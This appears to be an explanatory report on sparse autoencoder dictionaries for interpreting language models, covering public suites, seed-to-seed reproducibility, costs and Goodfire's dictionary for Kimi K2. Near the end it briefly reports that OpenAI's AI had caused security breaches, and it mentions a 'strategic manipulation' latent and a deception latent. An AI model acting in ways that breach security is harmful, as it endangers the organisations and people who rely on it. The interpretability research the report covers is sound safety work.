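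To test whether the rule for selecting latents matters, they also trained two SAEs at each of several layers, one with the original ReLU and sparsity penalty and one with OpenAI's TopK rule. The TopK SAEs used about 50 active latents per token, compared with about 150 for the ReLU SAEs, and reconstructed the activations as well or better. GPT-4o rated the latents from both as about equally easy to interpret, and the directions in one dictionary usually had close counterparts in the other.

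In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for seven of its own models. Five of the models are dense, meaning the whole network runs for each token, and the largest of these has 27 billion parameters. The other two, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The team published two groups of SAEs for each model, with one SAE per layer in each group, for a total of 14 groups and 544 SAEs. By the formula used above, training them all takes about 1,100 H100-hours, or a little over $3,000, per billion tokens, excluding harvesting.

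Alibaba's researchers wanted to show that dictionaries are useful for building models as well as for studying them. In one case, a Qwen model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers found a strongly active latent for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. They then used such latents in training, penalising the model when latents for the wrong language became active. They also amplified latents for repetition to make the model produce endless loops, which gave them examples of what to train against. Their interest is partly commercial, whereas the Google DeepMind team presents its suites mainly as a service to safety research.

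| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Llama Scope (2024) | Qwen-Scope (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Fudan and two other Shanghai institutes | Alibaba |
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, a few layers of 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B; Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B |
| Method | JumpReLU SAEs, one set of transcoders | JumpReLU SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B | TopK SAEs and transcoders | TopK SAEs |
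| Training text | Private, similar to Gemma 1's | Private, similar to Gemma 3's; public chat prompts | SlimPajama, a public collection | Private, from Qwen's own training data |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY 4.0 | None stated in the paper | Qwen's own licence |
| Disclosed cost | Over 20% of GPT-3's compute; 20 PiB stored | 110 petabytes stored; over a trillion parameters trained | One A100 per SAE is enough; no total | No figure in the account of training |

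Anyone can reuse Google's dictionaries under CC BY 4.0, even commercially, if they give credit. But in the model card for one of its 30-billion-parameter sets, Qwen forbids using the tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", and users who break the rule automatically lose their permission. It is unclear what the rule covers. For example, a company that copied the Qwen team's own experiments on language mixing would be changing a model's behaviour for a commercial purpose, so it might want legal advice first.

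### Suites made by individuals

Some producers are much smaller. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is one developer's set of TopK SAEs for all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each SAE has 40,960 latents and was trained on 110 million tokens of programming text, a small fraction of the 4 to 16 billion tokens that Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope. The SAEs leave 6% to 23% of the variance in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer.

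The computing for a suite like this costs little. Training all 64 SAEs takes about 1.8×10¹⁹ operations. If one run of the model supplies the activations for every layer, the total is about 16 H100-hours, or $50. Rerunning the whole model for each layer would raise the cost to around $800. Real costs are likely to be higher, since small projects seldom keep a chip as busy as these estimates assume.

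The developer wanted to speed up the model. A large model can run faster if a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large one only checks them. The SAEs helped the developer choose which information to give the draft model. Hiding the top 1,000 code latents at five layers cut the share of accepted guesses by 18.3%, while hiding random latents made almost no difference. The suite is probably much less useful for studying other subjects, such as how the model talks about politics, because it was trained only on code. Researchers with a narrow question could train a similar suite for their own field at a similar price.

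Other community releases cover a single layer. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) took about four hours to produce, including harvesting activations. A lack of tools can limit small producers before a lack of money does. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* required custom software because two standard interpretability libraries did not yet support the model's architecture.

### How a producer's choices reach users

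Researchers who download a suite accept its producer's decisions, starting with which model to study. Google and Alibaba each chose their own models. A researcher who wants ready-made dictionaries for every layer will probably end up working on Gemma, Qwen or Llama 3.1 8B, whether or not these are the best models for the question.

Default settings narrow the choice further. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most people looking for latents tied to some behaviour use residual-stream SAEs with 262,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. But the suite has SAEs at this level of sparsity for only four layers of each model (layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27-billion-parameter model). Anyone who follows the advice will look only at those layers, and may never find a concept that is clearest at layer 24. The SAEs for the remaining layers have either far fewer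 or far more active latents. A careful user could check them, but many users won't, since people download a suite to avoid this sort of decision.

The parts of a model that the dictionaries cover limit which questions researchers can answer. Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, so a researcher can see that a latent is active after layer 20, but not whether the attention heads or the MLP caused it. Llama Scope is better suited to that question because it has separate dictionaries for attention and MLP outputs.

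A dictionary's width also affects how specific its latents are, as it did for San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the larger Llama Scope dictionaries has a latent that fires only on Brexit, while the nearest match in the smaller dictionary for the same site is a general latent for historical movements.

Users can do least about the choice of training text. Google and Alibaba used private data, so outsiders can't retrain those dictionaries on the same text to see whether they get the same latents. He and colleagues at Fudan used public text but cut each document off at 1,024 tokens. When they tried longer documents, the reconstruction error towards the end of an 8,192-token text was 12% higher than on the training data. That increase is modest, but it might matter to someone studying long conversations.

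Most users encounter these dictionaries through a website, a code library or a course. Neuronpedia hosts interactive demos of both Gemma Scope suites, and three people who worked on the site helped Google DeepMind build the demos for the second. The site has also listed Qwen-Scope since the month Qwen-Scope was released. Its page for Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model lets visitors browse latents but does not run the model on new text, so they mostly see examples that someone else selected. For programmers, Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* lists the Qwen-Scope SAEs for that model by layer, with the name that the SAELens library uses to load each one.

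ARENA, a course that trains people for technical AI safety work, used the 2024 Gemma Scope in its teaching material. The announcement of Gemma Scope 2 included a plan to move the course to the new suite. If that happens, new researchers will learn interpretability on Google DeepMind's dictionaries and may well keep using them because they already know how. The choice is reasonable, since students need something that works on the first day, but it also means that one producer's update can change what beginners learn about the whole field.

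### How much do researchers depend on these suites?

The course and the software show that the suites are easy to adopt, but not how many results depend on them. According to McDougall and colleagues, the first Gemma Scope enabled work on hallucinations, secret knowledge in models and training safer models. Although they are describing the success of their own product, other people clearly used it.

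Some papers depend on public dictionaries and others don't. The paper on probe prompting mentioned earlier relied on a public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, and its experiments would have needed much more compute without it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* reports on transcoders that its researchers trained themselves for Llama 3.1 8B, a year after transcoders for the model's base version became available through Llama Scope. Few groups have the chips to do that. A handful of papers is too few to estimate the proportion that depends on public suites. A better test would be to count how many of the SAE papers at a major conference used dictionaries that their own researchers had trained.

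Dependence on public dictionaries is probably strongest in projects that need them for many layers. Tracing a computation through a 27-billion-parameter model takes dozens of matched dictionaries, and the practical options for most groups are to download an existing suite or study a different question.

Dependence also has benefits. He and colleagues hoped that public SAEs would become "a common language for researchers to communicate and share insights". When two groups use the same dictionary, they can compare results latent by latent, which is impossible if each has trained its own. Sharing a dictionary also avoids much duplicated work, but everyone who uses it may repeat the same mistake, particularly since retrained dictionaries often differ from one another.

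### More producers, but one main method

Between 2024 and 2026, the number of groups with a public all-layer suite grew from one to at least four, counting the individual developer. Together, their suites cover more models and use different training texts and licences. If one group stopped, researchers could still get dictionaries from the others, though not for the same models.

The four suites use similar methods. All are built around SAEs, with different rules for picking the active latents, and this difference is shrinking. The Fudan team trained its SAEs with TopK and then converted them to use a threshold, as in JumpReLU, with almost no change in quality. The transcoders and crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 differ somewhat more, but they still depend on sparse latents and linear decoders, and would fail if those were the wrong way to describe a model.

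*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible failure of this kind. Researchers often look for "reasoning" latents by selecting those more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Ma and colleagues took the top 100 such latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each latent, they inserted a few words that strongly activate it, such as "wait", into text without reasoning, and between 45% and 90% of the latents became active. For the rest, a language model wrote passages without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No latent passed all the tests.

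Their explanation has to do with sparsity. Suppose that an activation during reasoning is

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction for a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g is spread at random over k − 1 other directions, because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. Give the dictionary exactly the right directions, and use the original sparsity penalty with weight λ. On average, the share of the spread-out part that survives is then at most

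Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

With λ/b = 0.5, this limit is 48% when the reasoning is spread over 16 directions and 1.4% when it is spread over 100. The cue survives much more easily because all its strength lies in one direction, so the dictionary keeps the word "wait" but loses most of the reasoning that came with it.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. The JumpReLU penalty, which adds a fixed amount λ to the loss for each active latent, should have the same tendency. In this setting a direction is worth keeping only if its squared strength exceeds λ, and each direction gets weaker as the number of directions grows. The mathematical model is very simple, and Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments. Their definition of a reasoning latent is also strict, since a latent could track one part of reasoning without surviving every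 paraphrase. But if they are right, the suites from Google DeepMind, Fudan and Alibaba all share the problem, and a researcher could find that two of them agree perfectly on a result that is wrong.

The new producers chose the same method partly because SAEs were the best-tested option, and a company making its first suite has little reason to try something else. The existing software probably mattered too. All SAEs have the same few parts, so a library or website that handles one can handle the next with little extra work. A producer with an unfamiliar kind of decomposition would have to write the tools for using it and persuade people to learn them.

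This obstacle can be overcome. Neuronpedia's menu now includes Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, so the site accepts methods that don't use a list of latents. But Anthropic was already one of the largest producers of dictionaries.

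## Whether two dictionaries of the same model agree

SAE training starts from random numbers, and a different start can lead to a different list of latents. A published dictionary is therefore only one of many that the same recipe could have produced, and its users depend on chance as well as on the producer's choices. It would hardly matter that one organisation had done the work if everyone who followed its recipe got the same dictionary.

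### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the random numbers from which training starts. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open-weight model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

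Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

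Both figures are far above chance. Pythia 160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so almost no pair would reach 0.7 by chance. Still, more than half of the latents in each dictionary had no match in the other, and additional runs reduced that share slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

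Many of these unmatched latents were hard to interpret, but one fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its assigned partner in the second SAE fired on fragments of longer words. Someone who had only the second SAE might never learn that the model distinguishes such citations.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed. So the suite can't show how much its latents depend on the seed, even though it contains more than 2,000 SAEs.

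### How two different lists can both fit

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example with coloured shapes, which also works in a smaller version. Suppose a model sees only red or blue circles and squares. It represents a red square as r + s, a blue circle as b + c, and so on, where r, b, c and s are perpendicular directions. Here are two dictionaries of four latents each:

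- Dictionary A: r, b, c, s
- Dictionary B: r + c, r + s, b + c, b + s

A TopK SAE that may use two latents per input can reconstruct all four activations perfectly with either dictionary, so the training objective doesn't favour one over the other. But a researcher who searches for "blue" will find a latent for it in A, and only "blue circle" and "blue square" in B. The original sparsity penalty would favour B, which needs only one active latent per input.

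The tie depends on red and square having equal strength in every red square. If the two strengths vary separately, the model will sometimes produce an activation like 2r + s, which A can rebuild but B can't. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a general result of this kind. If activations are sparse sums of features, and the features combine in enough different ways and strengths, then no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity can rebuild the activations exactly. Nobody knows whether real activations meet these conditions, and real SAEs never rebuild activations exactly.

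### Which latents come back

The largest seed experiment is more encouraging than the first. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Position* that consistency is attainable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports almost complete agreement for a dictionary of only 15 latents.

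| Study | Model | Runs | Latents per SAE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 2 | 32,768 | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 2 | 131,000 | 30% shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 3 | 16,384 | Average similarity of 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 96 | 16,384 | 75% matched in an average run |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 5 | 15 | 93% matched |

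The rows are only roughly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared decoder directions alone, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. Song and colleagues report the average similarity of paired latents, not the share above a threshold. They also chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results, so their 0.80 is close to a best case. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added latents to SAEs for the same model.

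Common latents recur more reliably than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' experiment, average similarity between runs was 0.51 for the rarest group of latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. High-level latents also recur more reliably. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of the automatic labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. Removing unstable latents also harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency.

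The unstable latents together covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, but each run divided it differently, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 invented features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The latents for those 20 recurred about a quarter of the time, while the latents for the other 80 almost always recurred.

These results are fairly reassuring about a dictionary's main contents, but less so for safety work, where the concept of interest may be rare.

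### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete list of units that can't be divided further. They compared eight GPT-2 SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents with one run per size, and two Gemma Scope SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They counted a latent in the larger SAE as new if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma) with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE.

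In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) had no match in the smallest. Adding an unmatched latent to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. One such latent fired on the phrase "make sure".

To test whether latents divide further, the team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the one with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the labels of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained part of the Einstein latent could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, so the split is weaker evidence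 than the missing latents.

Peng and colleagues report that larger dictionaries contain most of the features in smaller ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Some broad latents disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones, but this stopped happening when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more latents at a time.

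The two results are compatible. Leask and colleagues' 57% is the share of a larger dictionary already present in a smaller one, and Peng and colleagues' 70% is the share of a smaller dictionary that survives in larger ones. A larger dictionary that contains most of the smaller one's features and many new ones would produce both results. Peng and colleagues also found that common features were more likely than rare ones to persist as the SAEs grew, so perhaps only the common features are stable. Embedding models may behave differently from models that predict text token by token, and Leask and colleagues tested no SAE as large as those for Claude or GPT-4.

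### Good scores from partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to doubt that a dictionary with good test scores has the right latents.

They first generated synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and trained four kinds of SAE on it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, each SAE explained 71% of the variance. Yet three of them, including a Matryoshka SAE, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, while the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

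The team then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with SAEs that had partly random components. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the scores for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma, with three runs for every measure except the label score, which comes from one run:

| Measure | Fully trained | Held near random start |
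|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAEs do surprisingly well, but calling them "random" overstates the restriction, because they could still have learned a good deal. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with the feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Its encoder was also free to learn.

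When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.57, but single latents still detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.69. Two such dictionaries with different seeds would have practically no directions in common, yet both would score respectably on the detection test. The experiment didn't match latents between runs, so it can't show what share would agree, but it does show that common quality scores are a poor substitute for checking agreement directly. Gerasimov and colleagues' stability test clearly separated SAEs for a trained GPT-2 from SAEs for a GPT-2 with random weights, even though the latter could also get high label scores.

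### Nearly identical inputs, different latents

Instability can also appear within one dictionary. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, August 2026) compared the sets of latents active on a noun with and without adjectives. One might expect the "shovel" latents to stay active in "yellow shovel" and some "yellow" latents to join them.

The experiment used 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, mainly on the smallest Gemma 3 model with a public SAE of about 16,000 latents. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents, and the share grew with each adjective. Models of up to 27 billion parameters gave broadly similar results. Each latent was compared with itself, so there was no retraining or matching by similarity.

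Some of this loss is probably correct behaviour. For example, a latent for "the word right after *a*" should switch off on the noun when an adjective separates it from *a*. Many of the other lost latents had been active on the noun in earlier layers, and their activations had only fallen below their thresholds. So if a latent is inactive on one phrase, that is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

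### Possible remedies

Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind adopted for Gemma Scope 2, should make dictionaries more reproducible by keeping broad latents from being split up, but the evidence is mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related method that trains one SAE to work with several different numbers of active latents. It raised the share of stable latents from 52% to 72% and cut the unstable share from 10% to 3%, with slightly worse reconstruction. But Song and colleagues got their most consistent results from TopK and a close variant, not from the Matryoshka SAE they tested. Bolik and colleagues found about the same loss of latents in Matryoshka SAEs as in other types.

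When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Pooling latents from several runs worked better. They kept the latents that recurred most often and trained briefly from there, and the resulting SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. Pooling requires several full runs, however, so it suits producers better than users. Tying each latent's encoder to its decoder during training takes less compute, and in *Aligned Training* (2026) it made SAEs with different seeds more alike on Gemma 2 2B.

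### Working with one published dictionary

A dictionary can be useful without being unique. If a latent reliably tracks a concept, and changing it changes the model's behaviour as expected, those results hold even if another run would have produced no such latent. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations and found that latents from different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35. Retraining the networks themselves, however, did not overturn its finding about how localised the latents' causal effects were.

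Claims about a dictionary's full set of latents need more care. A dictionary trained with one random seed may have no latent for deception, even if another trained on the same model with a different seed does. The same caution applies to counts, such as how many latents represent a subject, and to claims that a concept is a basic unit of the model's computation.

Someone who works on an open-weight model can check by training another SAE on the same layer. For the 65,536-latent SAE costed earlier, training a second seed alongside the first adds about $20 in chip time. Outsiders can't check whether, for example, the "strategic manipulation" latent for Claude Mythos Preview would appear in a second run.

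Gemma Scope 2 makes the check easier because it includes dictionaries trained with extra seeds. A user can look for a latent's counterpart in them without training anything. If the rates from GPT-2 applied to Gemma, a match in one extra seed would leave less than a 1% chance that the latent belongs to the unstable group. A failed match would be less informative, since only about 38% of the latents that fail are in that group.

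Dictionaries that one producer trains from different seeds share the same text and input scaling, so comparing them tests only the effect of the random start. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) shows that input scaling can also affect the result. In one synthetic test, removing an uneven scaling raised the average similarity between learned and true features from 0.51 to 0.91, without adding any information.

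*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. For a dictionary that many people will use, a stability score for each latent would be more helpful than a single average, because most users care about a few latents and need to know whether those would reappear in a dictionary trained with a different seed.

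## Goodfire's dictionary for a trillion-parameter model

The public suites from Google DeepMind, Fudan and Alibaba cover models with up to 35 billion parameters. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's weights are public, so the hard part was collecting activations from a model too large to fit on any single chip.

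### Capturing activations from a running server

The simplest way to harvest activations is to stop the model at the chosen layer and save them. At 100 tokens a second, which Goodfire gives as a typical speed for a naive setup, 3 billion tokens would take 347 days. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a faster way. Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, an open-source inference server (software that runs a large model for many users at once). Inference servers are fast because they constantly rearrange incoming text to keep the chips busy, but this makes activations harder to save.

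Goodfire prepared all the text in advance, so the model only had to process it. This is much faster than having the model generate text, because a language model can process many tokens of existing text at a time but generates new tokens one at a time, each depending on the ones before it. Generation was unnecessary because an SAE can learn from the activations a model produces while processing existing text.

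Kimi K2 runs on eight GPUs, each computing part of every layer. Goodfire read the residual stream just after the MLP added its output. By then the GPUs had combined their partial results, so the engineers did not have to assemble the activation from eight pieces.

Next, the engineers had to move the data off the GPU without stopping the model. The modified server copies each activation into a reserved buffer in the GPU's memory, which is quick and lets the model go straight on to its next calculation. The server also adds a short record to a queue, with the copy's location, details of the tokens it belongs to and a signal that shows when the copy is complete. A separate process on the CPU waits for the signal and moves the data into main memory, and another compresses the data and writes it to disk.

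The last step is to record which token each activation came from. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated documents into one long list and cuts long documents into chunks, so the activations for one document can arrive in several batches, mixed with those of other documents. Goodfire's software separates them by document and works out each token's position from the position of its chunk. Researchers need this record to label an SAE's latents, though not to train the SAE.

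### What the harvest cost

One node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second while saving activations. Ten nodes running for six hours give

14,000 × 10 × 21,600 s = 3.02 billion tokens,

which matches the 3 billion that Goodfire reports. They use 10 × 8 × 6 = 480 GPU-hours. The compressed activations take up about 33 terabytes, or 11,000 bytes per token. Kimi K2's activations have 7,168 entries, which need 14,336 bytes at 16 bits each, so the storage figure is plausible if compression saved about a quarter.

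At the November 2026 price of $2.95 an hour for an H100, the harvest's 480 GPU-hours would cost about $1,400. Goodfire does not name its chips, but it may have used a newer one with more memory, because Kimi K2 takes up 500 of the 640 gigabytes on eight H100s even at 4 bits per parameter. At twice the hourly price, the harvest would cost about $2,800.

Kimi K2 needs relatively little compute for a trillion-parameter model because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 32 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, reading 3 billion tokens takes 1.9×10²⁰ operations, or about 110 hours on one H100 at half its peak speed. If Goodfire used H100s, its harvest took more than four times as long as this estimate, and other harvesting estimates made the same way may be too low by a similar factor.

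The engineering saved far more money than a cheaper chip would have. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken close to a week on the same hardware. At the same rental rate, that would have cost almost $40,000.

Goodfire also does not give the width of its SAE. The table shows what the whole project would cost at two possible widths, using the earlier formula for training and the cheapest of the earlier labelling prices:

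| Item | 65,536 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting 3 billion tokens | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Storing 33 terabytes for a month | $600 | $600 |
| Training one SAE | $30 | $450 |
| Labelling every latent at $0.006 | $390 | $6,300 |

These sums cover a single SAE on one of Kimi K2's 61 layers, with no trial runs, although extra SAEs could reuse the stored activations. The table also omits the cost of producing the training text. If Goodfire used Kimi's own reasoning, which would make sense for a reasoning model, the model first had to generate that text at the slower speed. Staff time is probably the largest omission, since one engineer's monthly salary could easily exceed the total in either column.

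### A dictionary without a release

In its account, Goodfire announces no release of the SAE, the activations or the modified server. It shows a few latents and examples of steering, in which the researchers changed the model's chain of thought by turning latents up or down while it was reasoning. These examples suggest that at least some latents affect what the model does. But Goodfire does not report the reconstruction error, sparsity level or share of dead latents, so outsiders know less about the quality of this dictionary than about the quality of OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4.

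Other researchers therefore can't build on the Kimi SAE or use it as a reference dictionary, at least for now. Anyone who wants to study the same layer has to harvest its activations again.

### Training is getting cheaper

Two lines of work have made wide SAEs easier to train, one of which reduces the arithmetic. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides a dictionary into several smaller SAEs, called experts, and adds a router that sends each activation to just one of them. If 65,536 latents are divided among 16 experts, the encoder compares each activation with only 4,096 latents, which cuts its arithmetic to roughly a sixteenth. For a given amount of training compute, Switch SAEs reconstructed activations better than other SAEs with the same sparsity. However, two experts can learn the same latent, which wastes some of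 the width, and all the experts still take up memory.

Memory limits the width of an SAE on a single chip. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, the Goodfire researcher who writes as chanind-goodfire tested how much memory low-precision numbers can save. An SAE with 1,048,576 latents on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has 4.8 billion parameters. At 32 bits per number, its weights take up 19 gigabytes and the corrections computed at each step take up another 19. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, which take up 39 more. The total is 77 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte chip has too little room left for the language model and the intermediate results. With 16 bits for the weights and corrections and 8 bits for the averages, the total falls to about 29 gigabytes.

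This saving, and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, let the million-latent SAE train on a single H100 that was also running Gemma. The run lasted only 200 steps of 4,096 tokens each, or about 819,000 tokens in total. That is fewer than one token per latent, so the run shows that training fits in memory but gives no evidence that the dictionary would be good. At the measured speed, a run of 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours and cost $80. Recomputation alone allowed 524,288 latents at full precision, so the low-precision numbers doubled the width.

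The quality tests covered up to 524,288 latents, and the most careful comparison used 32,768. On 113 classification tasks, storing Adam's averages at 8 bits lowered the score by 0.0027 for Gemma, well within the 0.0056 spread between full-precision runs with different seeds. In a harder test, the 8-bit version reconstructed the first tokens of sequences 23 times worse than the full-precision one. These tokens have unusually large activations, about 14 times the normal size in Gemma, and chanind-goodfire had kept them out of training. Stochastic rounding, which rounds each number up or down at random so that small changes aren't always lost, reduced the gap to about a factor of two and slowed training by only 1.6%.

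Low precision can also change a dictionary in ways the training loss doesn't show. In SAEs that learn a threshold for each latent, as Google DeepMind's do, the full-precision run had 17 active latents per token and the 8-bit run had 70, with all other settings the same. Storing only the thresholds' averages at full precision largely fixed this in a shorter, single-seed test. A small team that saves memory this way may end up with a dictionary quite different from the one it meant to copy.

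The first attempt at the experiment saved no memory, because a few small full-precision quantities forced the largest array in the calculation to full precision too. Fixing this bug cut peak memory at one width from 42.7 to 22.5 gibibytes. This gain, like the modified inference server, came from skilled engineering, which small teams may find harder to get than chips.

### How far does cost keep others out?

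Goodfire's project is good evidence that organizations other than frontier labs can afford to make dictionaries for large models. Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters, yet the chips and storage for one SAE would cost a few thousand dollars. A university group with a modest grant could pay for that, and methods such as Switch SAEs and low-precision training should make wide dictionaries cheaper still.

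The view is more plausible for a full suite of dictionaries on a model of this size. Following Google DeepMind's practice of training dictionaries at three sites per layer would require 183 dictionaries for Kimi K2. The activations for 3 billion tokens would fill about 6,000 terabytes and cost around $110,000 a month to store at list price. To keep up with the model, each node would have to write about 28 gigabytes a second. A team could avoid the storage by running the model again for every site, but that would cost about $260,000. Training a million latents at each site would add $80,000, and labelling them all would cost more than $1.1 million. Narrower dictionaries would be much cheaper to train and label, but the team would still have to collect the same activations.

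Cross-layer transcoders are even harder to train. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so one for it would need 1,891 decoder matrices. With 32,768 latents per layer, as in ByteDance's Qwen transcoder, it would have about 460 billion parameters. If training time is proportional to parameter count, one run would take around 24,000 GPU-hours and cost $70,000. Even at low precision, the weights, corrections and running averages would take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory for Kimi K2 itself.

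A foundation or a start-up with investors could pay these bills, so cost alone doesn't limit full suites to frontier labs. Engineers who can build such a transcoder, or modify an inference server without slowing it down, are probably scarcer than funding.

### A rival's investment and a possible buyer

Goodfire counts as an outside producer because it doesn't develop the frontier models it studies, but it has ties to two companies that do. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic and reports that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches.

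The talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who studies individual neurons at Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

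The importance of Anthropic's investment depends on its size and the rights that come with it. A small stake without a board seat would give Anthropic little say over what Goodfire studies. A purchase by OpenAI would have mattered much more, because one of the few dictionary producers outside the large labs would have become part of one. OpenAI could have decided which models Goodfire's researchers worked on and what they published.

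### Goodfire inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. The other three, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in some detail, which gives an idea of what an outside producer can expect, but each group has its own agreement, so those terms may not apply to Goodfire.

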